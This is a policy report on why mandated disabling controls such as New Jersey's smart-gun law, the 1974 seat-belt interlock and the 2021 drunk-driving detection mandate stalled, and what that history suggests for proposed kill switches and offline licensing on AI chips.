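# Why mandated remote-disable technologies have stalled, and what that means for AI chips

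## Disabling controls: who can switch a device off, and how

A disabling control stops a product from working, or limits what it can do, unless some condition is met. A handgun that fires only for its authorised users has such a control, as does a phone that its owner can lock remotely after a theft. A car that refused to start for a drunk driver would also have one. Lawmakers like the idea because a rule built into a product applies at the moment of use, even when no police officer is present.

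Few of the products that lawmakers have singled out have a disabling control, though. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law under which every handgun on sale in the state would have to be a "smart gun" within two to three years of the state approving a suitable model. The law was in effect from 2003 to 2019, but the state never implemented it, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a summary by the gun-violence prevention group Giffords. In November 2021 the US Congress ordered a rule, due within three years, requiring drunk-driving prevention technology in all new passenger cars. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why there is still no rule and gives no date for one.

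Phones are an exception. Plural Policy's *Smartphones* (2014), a page from a bill-tracking service, records that California's governor signed a law in August 2014 covering smartphones made from July 2015. Theft locks are now standard on phones. Makers of many other consumer devices have also gained the power to switch them off, without any law requiring it. For other products, the technology often exists and a legislature sometimes requires it, but the products still go on sale without it.

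A disabling control needs a part that stops the product and a part that decides when to stop it. The first part is usually easier to build, so the technology may exist for one and not the other. This partly explains why some mandates have stalled. NHTSA says ignition interlocks, which make a driver blow into a device before the engine will start, already work well for people with drunk-driving convictions. But the 2021 law requires cars to detect alcohol or impairment accurately without any action by the driver, and NHTSA found no product on the market that could do this. A phone lock needs no such sensor because the owner decides that the phone is gone.

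### What people call a kill switch

In public debate, "kill switch" can mean several different things. Strictly, it means a remote disable, which is a disabling control that someone away from the device can trigger. An interlock sits wholly inside the device and blocks operation until a condition is met, such as the seat belt being fastened. Bricking means using software to make a device unusable permanently or indefinitely.

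The car mandate requires an interlock, because the sensor and the stop are both in the car and the definition includes no outside operator. The statute calls for technology that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects an impaired driver. It is nevertheless commonly called the "Kill Switch Law", according to *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* in CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers. By July 2026 the rumour that officials would soon be turning cars off had spread so widely on social media that Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports, in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*, both set out to correct it.

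For computer chips, the confusion over the term "kill switch" is different. In August 2025 NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement objecting to controls that could disable its processors remotely "without user knowledge and consent". Engineers use the term more broadly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of proposed designs, applies it to chips that halt when a licence runs out. A buyer could know about such a licence and agree to it in the purchase contract, which would make NVIDIA's objection about consent much weaker. NVIDIA also objects that any built-in switch is a single point of failure for attackers to find, and the buyer's consent would not address that problem.

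*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI model that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The order would apply to the model, regardless of the hardware it runs on.

### Four questions

The security writer Bruce Schneier raised most of the relevant worries early. Schneier (2008), in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, discussed a Microsoft patent application for devices that would accept broadcast orders, so that phones went quiet in concert halls and cameras stopped working in museums. Schneier wanted to know who would get the authority to limit other people's devices, what would keep them from abusing it, and whether an owner could override the order. With a question about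 malfunction added, these make four that apply to any disabling control:

1. Who holds the switch?
2. Does the trigger sit inside the device, or can someone pull it remotely?
3. What happens when the control fails?
4. Can the user override it or opt out?

The switch holder is whoever can trigger or lift the control, and it may be the owner, the maker, a lender or a government. Much of the political dispute is about who holds the switch. NVIDIA rejects any comparison between a chip kill switch and the "find my phone" feature because the phone's user controls that feature and can leave it off. It instead compares the kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Ansari's survey, which takes an engineering perspective, similarly finds that the main objection to remotely disabling AI chips is political, since many states would not accept one authority holding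 that much leverage over them. Some researchers have suggested that several governments share the switch, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Smart guns and drunk-driving detection both act locally, without a remote operator or a network connection. Their history is direct evidence about what happens when a government orders that a product not work for certain people, but only indirect evidence about remote control. A gun owner's fear that the grip sensor will misread a wet hand also applies to a chip that could misjudge its user. It is much less relevant to a foreign ministry being able to disable another country's data centres.

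Offline licensing, one of the main proposals for AI chips, combines control by the device with control from outside. A chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, a small file with an expiry date and a cryptographic signature that lets the chip confirm who issued it. The chip stops itself when the licence expires, so the issuer can disable it by not sending a new one.

A control fails open if the device keeps working when the control malfunctions or loses contact, and it fails closed if the device stops. A control can also err while working as designed. A false positive occurs when the control mistakes a permitted use for a forbidden one, and a wrongful shutdown occurs when a device stops that should have been running. Even rare errors add up when people use a product constantly. Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA warns that a drunk-driving detector with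 99.9 percent accuracy could still err millions or tens of millions of times annually, by stopping sober drivers or letting drunk ones drive.

If a car's detector breaks, it may well be right for the car to fail open, meaning it keeps running, since the road would be about as dangerous as it is today. There is less room to do this with a chip control aimed at smugglers. If the chip kept running whenever it lost contact with the licence issuer, a smuggler could defeat the control by unplugging a cable.

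Existing laws differ on whether an owner can turn the control off. Under Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), an authorised user can turn off the phone lock or opt out of it at any time, and the lock must be reversible, which rules out bricking. New Jersey defines a personalised handgun as one whose locking feature "cannot be deactivated", even by the lawful owner. Both controls protect an owner against strangers, so California's lawmakers could let owners decline the protection. Drunk-driving detection and chip licensing restrain the person in possession of the device, so letting that person opt out would defeat the purpose.

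The table places the main cases on the four questions. Where designs differ, the entries describe the usual arrangement.

| Case | Switch holder | Trigger | Result of a wrongful stop | Override or opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart gun (New Jersey definition) | No outside party; the gun recognises authorised users | Inside | The gun does not fire for its owner | None |
| Seat-belt interlock | No outside party; a belt sensor decides | Inside | The car does not start for a belted driver | Fastening the belt releases it |
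| Drunk-driving detection | No outside party; sensors decide | Inside | A sober driver cannot drive | None in the statutory definition |
| Vehicle immobiliser | Lender, carmaker or police | Remote | A driver in good standing loses the car | At the holder's discretion |
| Phone kill switch (California) | Authorised user | Remote | The phone locks until the user restores it | Yes, at any time |
| Consumer device disabled by its maker | Maker | Remote | A working device stops or loses functions | At the maker's discretion |
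| Equipment from a foreign supplier | Supplier, perhaps under its government's orders | Remote | The buyer's service halts | Only by cutting the connection or replacing the part |
| AI chip with offline licensing (proposed) | Licence issuer: maker or government | Inside, when no new licence arrives | A lawful user's chip slows or stops | None, if it is to work against smugglers |

### What "stalled" can mean

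Mandates can stall at several points, for different reasons at each. Some never pass, and requirements for an off-switch in AI chips have not passed yet. Researchers have published designs and some policymakers have shown interest, but Ansari rates the hardware as still needing research and its political prospects as speculative.

Other mandates pass but are later undone. New Jersey's legislature replaced the 2002 handgun law with an act approved on 16 July 2019, which includes a repealer section (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2019). The new act requires much less. Once a state commission has approved a smart gun, each licensed dealer must offer at least one for sale, but can still sell as many conventional guns as it likes.

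The car mandate remains law but is not in force. CBT News reports that NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline and that a House bill to repeal the mandate is in committee. The statute allows the department up to three more years if no workable standard is possible. Fix (2026) wrote in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a critical opinion column, that the agency had still issued no regulations as of October 2026.

Finally, a product may be technically available and go unsold. WPG Talk Radio's *Four New NJ Gun Laws, Including Revamped Push for ‘Smart Guns’* reported in 2019 that no American shop stocked smart guns, seventeen years after New Jersey's first law, and that many people blamed the law. The first approved model would have started a countdown to a ban on all other handguns, so manufacturers faced threats of a boycott. Giffords gives a different reason, that no handgun on the market met the legal definition.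 The two accounts are compatible, since a threatened boycott is a good reason not to bring a qualifying gun to market. New Jersey therefore fits three of these categories: its law went unimplemented for sixteen years, the guns went unsold throughout, and the state then repealed the law.

### Why AI chips entered the discussion

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, and most such chips sit in data centres. They attract regulators partly because they are made and kept in relatively few places. Ansari notes that large training runs draw conspicuous amounts of power, that governments can restrict access to the chips, and that computing, unlike data or algorithms, comes in countable units. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made advanced chips, and three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated the business. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch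 AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If a handful of chip designers adopted a feature, it would eventually reach most of the world's new AI hardware. One estimate in Ansari's survey allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread, by which time manufacturing may be less concentrated.

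The more immediate reason is smuggling. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, the rules on which goods may go to which countries and users, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has a chip once it has left the country. In one case it describes, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller, put them in a data centre there to fool inspectors, and then sent them on to China. Creating such a company takes hours or days, but exposing it can take years. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though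 nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. A chip that stopped working in the wrong hands would be worth very little to a smuggler. CNAS also makes the commercial argument that if sellers could control who used a chip after export, the government might not need to restrict whole classes of buyers in advance.

On-chip governance means using features in AI chips, their firmware or their packaging to monitor, verify or restrict how people use them. It includes both tracking chips and disabling them. Location verification only tracks them. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. That can be enough to confirm that it is not in China. The check doesn't change how the chip runs, so if the chip turns up in the wrong country, somebody still has to investigate. Geofencing combines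 tracking with a disabling control, so that a device stops working, or works less well, outside or inside a defined area. The Chip Security Act, the chip bill furthest along in Congress, would require the tracking part. Its March 2026 text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require "reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has gone astray. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as ways to provide that verification.

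## Smart guns and the New Jersey law

A smart gun, which New Jersey law calls a personalised handgun, has to recognise the person holding it before they pull the trigger. Designers have tried two main methods. In the older one, the owner wears a ring, wristband or watch containing a radio chip like those in office door badges, and the gun unlocks when the chip is close. Because the gun detects only the chip, anyone holding the gun near the owner's ring can fire it. The newer method uses biometrics, meaning a fingerprint, a face or both.

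Biofire, a Colorado start-up, sells a biometric 9mm pistol for home defence. The gun scans for a fingerprint and a face at once and accepts "whichever one it gets first", according to its lead designer in Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric 'Smart Gun' reaches pre-orders*. Kloepfer (2025), Biofire's founder and chief executive, described the mechanism to a Massachusetts commission in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer*. No mechanical part connects the trigger to the firing pin. At each trigger pull, the electronics determine in under a millisecond whether the gun fires, and it locks again as soon as the user lets go. The owner chooses up to five authorised users, and the gun has no wireless connection.

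A smart gun stays locked when it fails to recognize the person holding it. That is the purpose if the person is a child or a thief, but if the owner's battery is flat during a break-in, it is a wrongful shutdown when the owner needs the gun. According to the Massachusetts Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology's *Final Report* (2025), Biofire's second sensor is meant to make wrongful shutdowns less likely, and the battery lasts up to a month and gives several warnings before it runs down. The commission also notes that if the owner dies unexpectedly without having added another user, nobody can use the gun again.

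### Early prototypes and the Smith & Wesson boycott

Engineers had working prototypes before any state required smart guns. *Technologies of Violence*, a 2025 law review article by Blocher and Buccafusco, describes federal grants of more than $12 million between 1997 and 2014. In the 1990s, Colt spent over half a million dollars of federal money on a pistol that relied on a signal from a wristband. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, planned to buy twenty for trials at police academies, but Colt ended the project in 2000. By 1998, a small company called iGun had a shotgun that worked with a ring and passed all the relevant reliability tests, but it had shelved the gun by 2002. FN, a Belgian manufacturer, used more than $2 million in federal money to build a 9mm handgun that fired hundreds of times without misreading its user. FN stopped work in 2006,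 when the grant ended.

Smith & Wesson, another large American gun maker, worked on a sensor that identified users by their skin. In 2000 it made an agreement with the Clinton administration that included developing smart guns. The agreement offered the company relief from some of the lawsuits that many cities were bringing against gun makers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group, said Smith & Wesson had "run the white flag of surrender", and customers boycotted it. Colt met a similar reaction. According to Blocher and Buccafusco, both companies lost so many sales that they faced bankruptcy and changed hands.

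Blocher and Buccafusco treat these losses as part of the backlash against New Jersey's smart-gun law, but the agreement came two years before the law. They also date both companies' withdrawal from smart-gun research to 2000. That date is doubtful for Smith & Wesson, because they report in the same article that the company received several million dollars in research funding during the following decade. Gun owners had punished a major manufacturer for cooperating with the government before any state had a mandate. Smart guns may not have been their only grievance, since the agreement also covered gun locks and dealers' sales practices.

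### A ban that began with the first sale

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 set no date for its ban on ordinary handguns. The date depended on when somebody started selling a smart one:

1. A company puts a smart gun on sale anywhere in the United States.
2. New Jersey's attorney general decides that the gun meets the state's definition.
3. A waiting period of two to three years begins.
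4. When it ends, dealers in New Jersey may sell only smart guns as new handguns.

Sources differ on how long the waiting period was and when it began. The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, reported in 2023 that it was 30 months from the first sale, while Blocher and Buccafusco say it was three years. Giffords counts the period from the attorney general's approval.

Loretta Weinberg and Richard Codey, the state senators who wrote the law, intended it as an incentive. Weinberg believed the gun industry was resisting the technology and compared the requirement to the laws on seat belts and airbags. Blocher and Buccafusco explain that the first company with an approved gun would have had New Jersey's market for new handguns almost to itself until competitors caught up or paid to use its patents.

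But the trigger also gave everyone who preferred ordinary handguns a reason to stop that first company. Opponents could prevent New Jersey's ban by keeping the first model off the shelves in every state, and a shop is much easier to pressure than a legislature. Boycotting an early seller would achieve little under a law with a fixed date, such as California's for phones, because the law takes effect whatever any one company does. The large manufacturers had little reason to help bring a smart gun to market, because they made their money from the guns that New Jersey's law would have banned.

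The law was tested in 2014, when two American shops announced plans to sell the iP1, a .22-calibre pistol from the German company Armatix that unlocked by radio signal from a companion watch. After the Oak Tree Gun Club in California agreed to stock it, gun-rights activists called for a boycott and published the owner's personal details online. Oak Tree quickly removed all mention of Armatix and denied ever having sold the gun. The owner of the second shop, in Maryland, received death threats. According to The Trace, activists were trying to block any product that would start the countdown to New Jersey's smart-gun mandate.

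New Jersey's attorney general found that the iP1 did not meet the legal definition of a personalised handgun, so it would not have led to a ban. The pistol's lock also proved easy to defeat. But the activists could not be sure of the attorney general's decision in advance, so from their point of view it was safer to make sure no gun was on sale for the attorney general to approve.

### The 2019 replacement

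Weinberg realized that the law was not working and campaigned for years to change it. Governor Chris Christie vetoed a replacement in 2016, so the original trigger stayed in place until 2019, when the legislature passed a milder law that Weinberg had written.

The new law, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning personalized handguns* (2019), set up a seven-member commission to keep a roster of approved smart guns. Like the old ban, the law's duty on dealers starts with the arrival of a product. Once the first gun is on the roster, dealers have 60 days to start stocking at least one approved model. They must display it prominently, with a sign explaining what it offers that traditional handguns do not. A dealer who sells its last one has 21 days to order another. Giffords lists the penalties as a fine of up to $500 for a first offence and up to $1,000 for a second, then a six-month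 suspension of the dealer's licence.

The commission has worked slowly. It did not begin meeting until 2022 and approved its nine criteria in June 2023 (Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission, *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution*, 2023). The ninth requires an application to come from the manufacturer or its authorised distributor or dealer, or to have the consent of one of them. In May 2023, The Trace had asked whether the commission could add a gun to the roster without an application, and the attorney general's office would only repeat the wording of the statute. Under the ninth criterion the commission cannot, so the stocking requirement never begins if no company agrees to take part.

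The criteria require a gun to resist being fired by strangers, but they set no standard for how reliably it must recognise its owner, which is the main worry for many buyers. The commission looked for reliability standards the industry already used for other handguns and found only one, which covers dropping and other mishandling.

Testing rules could still fill this gap. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized 'smart' handguns* (2023), the next steps were to design those rules and an application process. In April 2025, the office's official commission page, *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, still described the process for listing a gun as being created. The roster law remained in force in 2026 (New Jersey Statutes, *Definitions relative to personalized handguns; roster*), but dealers have no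 guns to stock under it until the commission approves one.

### Biofire stays off the roster

Biofire unveiled its pistol and began taking orders in April 2023. KUNC's *First commercially available 'smart guns' are available for sale in the US* (2023) called it the first smart gun on the American market. The company announced its first deliveries in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). Kloepfer testified that by early 2025 Biofire could sell the gun in all fifty states. If the 2002 law had still been in force, the first deliveries could have led to a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey by about early 2027.

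Biofire refused to submit its gun even under the milder law. "There is not a world where Biofire will be applying for inclusion," Kloepfer told The Trace in 2023, and in the 2025 testimony Kloepfer repeated that the company had not submitted the gun and would not. Inclusion would require all of New Jersey's more than 300 gun shops to stock it, and Biofire wants the goodwill of dealers. Weinberg replied that a manufacturer should care more about developing a good product than about whether shops have to sell it. But Margot Hirsch, who runs a foundation that promotes smart-gun technology, also opposed the law and told The Trace that even the 2019 version had created obstacles.

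Kloepfer argued that a full mandate would amount to a gun ban. Biofire makes one model, for use at home, while the ordinary market offers thousands of models for many uses. The company could not make enough guns to supply a whole state. The pistol costs about $1,500, two to three times the price of a standard handgun according to Blocher and Buccafusco. Kloepfer also pointed out that a mandate would give Biofire a monopoly until other companies caught up. Companies rarely turn down a monopoly, which makes the testimony more persuasive. However, Biofire also has a commercial reason to oppose mandates, because its customers are gun owners who might otherwise boycott it, as they did Smith & Wesson.

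Biofire still opposed mandates in 2026. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board says in its annual report to the state's governor and legislature, *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), that the company raised its opposition without being asked and has testified against mandates in several states.

Biofire alone cannot prevent New Jersey's rule from taking effect, because it now has competitors. The Maryland board counted three smart guns on sale in the United States as of June 2026. Lodestar, a small manufacturer, lists a $995 pistol that uses a fingerprint, a PIN code and a Bluetooth connection, and recommends charging it daily. Free State Firearms in Kansas sells one for $1,895 to $3,495 that works with a radio ring. If either company applied to New Jersey and the commission approved its gun, every dealer in the state would have to stock an approved model.

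### How many people want one

Surveys of demand for smart guns have produced very different results, partly because their questions differed. In 2013 the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, found that 14 percent of Americans would be willing to buy one. In 2016 researchers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health found that 59 percent were willing, 18 percent were unwilling and the rest were undecided.

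The Johns Hopkins researchers asked people whether, if they were buying a new handgun, they would be willing to buy a "childproof" one. Someone who never intends to own a gun could easily say yes to that, but would probably say no if simply asked about buying a smart gun. The word "childproof" also draws attention to the benefit and away from the battery and sensors. In the NSSF survey, 74 percent of respondents were worried about the reliability of battery-powered locks. Among gun owners, who are the most likely customers, the share in the Johns Hopkins survey willing to buy a childproof gun fell to about four in ten.

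Each side has accused the other of bias. The NSSF said that the Johns Hopkins team had a gun-control agenda, and the team pointed out that gun makers fund the NSSF. A later Johns Hopkins survey, from 2019, narrowed the disagreement by finding that most gun owners supported the sale of smart guns but were unlikely to buy one. Seventy percent of respondents doubted that the technology would work, and 56 percent were concerned about the cost. The NSSF welcomed the survey as confirmation of its own findings.

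Blocher and Buccafusco argue that a smart-gun company does not need most people to want its product. U.S. gun manufacturing is a $10 billion industry, so even a small share could be profitable. They add that attitudes to new technology can change quickly. The share of Americans interested in an electric car rose from 31 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2020. But few of those interested were buying one, which is a reason to be cautious about the gun surveys too.

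Sales figures would be better evidence, but none of the three companies has published any. Kloepfer reported "thousands" of deposits from customers across the country. The Maryland board describes distribution as limited and the market as niche.

### Objections from gun owners, police and manufacturers

The most common objection is that a gun for self-defence must work every time. The Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association's *Written Testimony Regarding Personalized Firearms & Microstamping Technology* (2025) warned of flat batteries, sensor errors and interference from the surroundings, and doubted that smart guns could serve a household where several adults need access. Biofire's limit of five users should be enough for most households. The chiefs opposed a mandate and preferred gun safes, many of which now open with a fingerprint. Kloepfer counters that owners have to remember to lock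 a safe, while the Biofire gun locks itself whenever they put it down.

There is little independent evidence on the reliability of smart guns. When Maryland's board reviewed the Biofire gun in 2024, it asked for the results of outside tests of the company's security and reliability claims. According to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025), Biofire either could not provide them or would not say publicly that it had commissioned any. The board approved the gun for sale but said it was not endorsing the technology. It knew of no published study of the technology since a National Institute of Justice review in 2013. In Massachusetts, the gun passed the standard laboratory tests. The gun owners' group GOAL asked whether tests designed for ordinary pistols were suitable for a biometric one, according to its *Notes on the Firearm Control Advisory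 Board Meeting for February 14, 2025* (2025). Critics therefore cannot show that current smart guns often fail, though Biofire has not published evidence that failures are rare.

The self-defence objection also raises a constitutional question. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a storage rule because it required owners to keep guns locked even when they needed them for self-defence. The comparison is imperfect because a smart gun is supposed to unlock for its owner in that situation. But a court might see a mandate as closer to the rule in *Heller* if the guns sometimes failed to unlock.

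Maryland's board also noted that investigators could not test-fire a seized smart gun, because it would not recognise them. If the company gave police a way round the lock, this would show that the lock could be bypassed. The board also worried that owners would leave smart guns in the open, and was unsure whether doing so would satisfy the state's storage rules. Most police officers need a gun they can carry on duty, and the board considers the Biofire and Lodestar pistols unsuitable for that. Free State announced in April 2026 that a sheriff's office in Texas was using its gun when transporting prisoners.

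American product-liability law gives manufacturers of ordinary guns a reason to be wary of smart guns. An injured person can often help prove that a design is defective by showing that a safer one was feasible. As long as nobody sells a workable smart gun, a manufacturer can answer that no feasible alternative exists. Once somebody does, the parents of a child shot with an ordinary pistol could argue that the maker should have used the safer design. A maker of smart guns faces the opposite risk, that an owner will sue because the gun did not unlock.

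The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 greatly reduced the first risk by blocking most lawsuits against gun makers over the criminal use of their products. It still allows some claims over defective designs, but generally not when the shooting was a deliberate crime, so a smart gun is most likely to matter in lawsuits over accidents. Blocher and Buccafusco argue that this protection has also held back safety improvements, because the threat of lawsuits has pushed other industries to make safer products. But they attribute Colt's and Smith & Wesson's withdrawal to lost sales. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible additional motive, but there is no direct evidence for it.

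### Mandate, weak demand or immature technology

Kloepfer says the 2002 law kept smart guns off the market for years by antagonising gun owners and deterring investors. The Maryland board finds some support for this in its annual reports, because for years it had almost nothing to describe and products began to appear only after New Jersey dropped the ban. But Kloepfer had been working on the technology since about 2012 and founded Biofire in 2016, while the ban was still law, and the pistol took more than seven years to develop. So some of the delay was engineering time, and a product might have arrived in the early 2020s regardless of the law.

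Blocher and Buccafusco are also unsure how much to blame the law, because the shops in California and Maryland were not subject to it. They think it just as likely that a small group of determined gun buyers kept smart guns off the market. This understates the law's reach. A sale in California could have started the countdown to New Jersey's mandate, which gave that group its reason to go after a shop there. The law is the best explanation for the events of 2014.

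The law cannot explain why Colt gave up in 2000, and it does not fully explain the lack of investment in later years. Many investment funds refuse to put money into weapons of any kind, and venture capitalists generally prefer software, which is cheaper to develop and expand than hardware. One venture capitalist called smart guns "uninvestable". Start-ups often hope that a larger company will buy them, but the large gun makers were not interested. Despite these obstacles, Biofire has raised over $50 million.

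Immature technology explains the early years less well than it first appears to, because the iGun and FN prototypes both did well in tests. But it is harder to produce an affordable gun that people trust for every purpose than one that passes a test. Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that a smart gun costs four times as much to manufacture as an ordinary one, and the Maryland board concluded in 2026 that no smart gun had yet proved broadly reliable.

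A July 2025 vote in Massachusetts suggests that much of the opposition is to compulsion. The special commission recommended a five-year sales-tax exemption for smart guns by ten votes to two, and the NSSF's representative and both members appointed by the legislature's minority leaders voted for it. The same three voted against requiring new semi-automatic handguns to stamp a traceable code on their cartridge cases. The comparison is only suggestive because stamping a code doesn't disable a gun, but it fits the NRA's stated position that it does not object to smart guns as long as the market decides.

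Removing the mandate has not created a large market. All three smart guns on sale in June 2026 came from small companies, and the Maryland board knew of no major manufacturer with public plans to make one.

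## Cars that refuse to start: seat-belt interlocks and drunk-driving detection

Cars provide better evidence than smart guns, which few people have bought, of how the public reacts to a mandatory disabling control in daily use. In 1973 the federal government began requiring new passenger cars to have an interlock that stopped them from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Congress banned the requirement the following year. In 2021 Congress ordered a second control, to prevent drunk driving. Five years later NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, has yet to propose a rule.

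### The 1974 seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s NHTSA hoped to protect people whether or not they wore a belt, mainly with airbags. From January 1972 it let carmakers either install this kind of automatic protection or fit a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted with the car in gear. Nearly all of them chose the buzzer, according to *Buckling Up* (2004), a study of seat-belt technology by the Transportation Research Board of the US National Academies. Drivers soon learned to silence it by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them, or by knotting it so that it could not retract.

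When airbags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required an interlock as a stopgap. The rule took effect on 15 August 1973 and covered cars of the 1974 model year. The interlock worked in a fixed order:

1. A sensor detected that someone was sitting in a front seat.
2. The system checked that the person had then fastened the belt, or at least pulled it out by more than four inches.
3. If so, the starter worked. If not, the engine would not start.
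4. If anyone unfastened a belt during the trip, a warning sounded.

The belt had to move after the person sat down, so drivers could no longer defeat the system by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat. But the seat sensor responded to weight, and drivers complained that a dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Drivers also had to buckle up just to let the engine idle or move the car a few yards.

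NHTSA had done little testing. The Transportation Research Board found only one agency-funded study from before the rule that compared interlocks with buzzers, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50 percent in cars with a buzzer and 56 percent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and drivers with more demanding systems disliked them more.

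People have less reason to tamper with a rental car than with their own, so the results were a poor guide to what would happen in private cars. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that the buzzer had no detectable effect in private cars.

### A large but shrinking effect on belt use

Once the interlock was on the road, it worked much better than the buzzer. A researcher who observed drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities found that 59 percent wore belts in 1974 cars with interlocks, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars with buzzers and 23 percent in 1972 cars with no reminder. The share wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt rose from 7 percent in the 1973 cars to 48 percent in the 1974 cars. NHTSA's survey of 19 cities found a similar increase in belt use, from about 28 to about 67 percent. The rental study had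 therefore overestimated the buzzer's effect and underestimated how much the interlock would improve on it.

The gains shrank over time as many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, but few safety measures of the period changed behaviour as much or as quickly. The House of Representatives still voted 339 to 49 against it in August 1974. The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments, which became law that October, barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

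False positives like the dog on the seat added to the anger but were probably not its main cause. Only about a quarter of drivers wore belts before the interlock, no state law required them to, and many doubted that belts made them safer. Even an interlock that worked perfectly would have obstructed most drivers every time they got into the car. The Transportation Research Board also blames the rapid introduction and the lack of field trials, which left the public unprepared.

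NHTSA replaced the interlock with a warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. It then tested the reminder in rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1 percent of drivers with the chime wore their belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder. The chime had no measurable effect, but it remained the federal standard for decades.

Congress loosened the ban in 2012, in a transport law known as MAP-21. The law removed the eight-second limit on buzzers and allowed NHTSA to accept an interlock as one way of meeting a safety standard. A carmaker may choose to fit an interlock, but NHTSA still cannot require one.

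Belt use eventually rose, reaching 75 percent by the time of the 2004 study, largely because states passed belt laws and the police enforced them. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over any policy that forced people to buckle up, including fines. But by 1992, 93 percent of the population lived under a belt law. Opposition to mandatory belt use weakened as wearing belts became normal, which suggests that the interlock failed partly because it came too early.

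### What Congress ordered in 2021

The drunk-driving mandate is Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, and its supporters call it the HALT Drunk Driving Act. It requires NHTSA to write a standard for new passenger vehicles, and the technology can take one of three forms:

- a system that can "passively monitor the performance of a driver" and accurately identify possible impairment;
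- a system that can "passively and accurately detect" a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams per decilitre in most states;
- a combination of the two.

In every case, the system must also be able to "prevent or limit" driving when it detects a problem. The word "limit" allows a milder response than keeping the car from starting, such as capping its speed.

The word "passively" has caused most of the difficulty. NHTSA interprets it as requiring the system to work without any direct action by the people in the car. That rules out both the breath-tube interlocks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers and newer sensors that the driver must blow towards.

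NHTSA has to issue the rule only if it would satisfy the general law on vehicle safety standards, which requires a standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. If no standard can yet meet those requirements, the deadline of 15 November 2024 can move by up to three years. NHTSA must explain the delay to Congress every year. If there is still no rule ten years after Congress passed the mandate, NHTSA must report the barriers to Congress and recommend how to remove them.

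None of this requires the government to have remote access. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found no mention of a "kill switch" in the law. A spokesperson for the main sensor programme told PolitiFact that third parties, including the police, would not have access to the systems or see drivers' results. Lenders and others use a separate technology to disable cars remotely.

However, the definition does not prohibit a car from storing its readings or sending them elsewhere, and carmakers have already sold driving data without their customers' knowledge. Consumer Reports says some of those customers' insurance premiums then rose, and it wants the sensors to work only within the car and collect no more data than they need. The worry about data is therefore better founded than the worry about officials switching cars off.

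### Breath, touch and cameras

Since 2008, NHTSA and a non-profit group set up by the car industry have been developing two alcohol sensors in a programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). A breath sensor samples the air the driver naturally exhales on getting into the car and estimates its alcohol content, which corresponds closely to blood alcohol. A touch sensor in the start button or steering wheel shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back at wavelengths that alcohol absorbs.

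Breath and touch sensors can both take a reading before the car moves, when the safest response, keeping the car in park, is still possible. But in its January 2024 notice, NHTSA asked whether mouthwash, vaping or alcohol spilled on clothing could mislead a breath sensor, and whether drivers in cold places would have to take off their gloves to use a touch sensor. A sober passenger could also press the touch sensor's button for a drunk driver.

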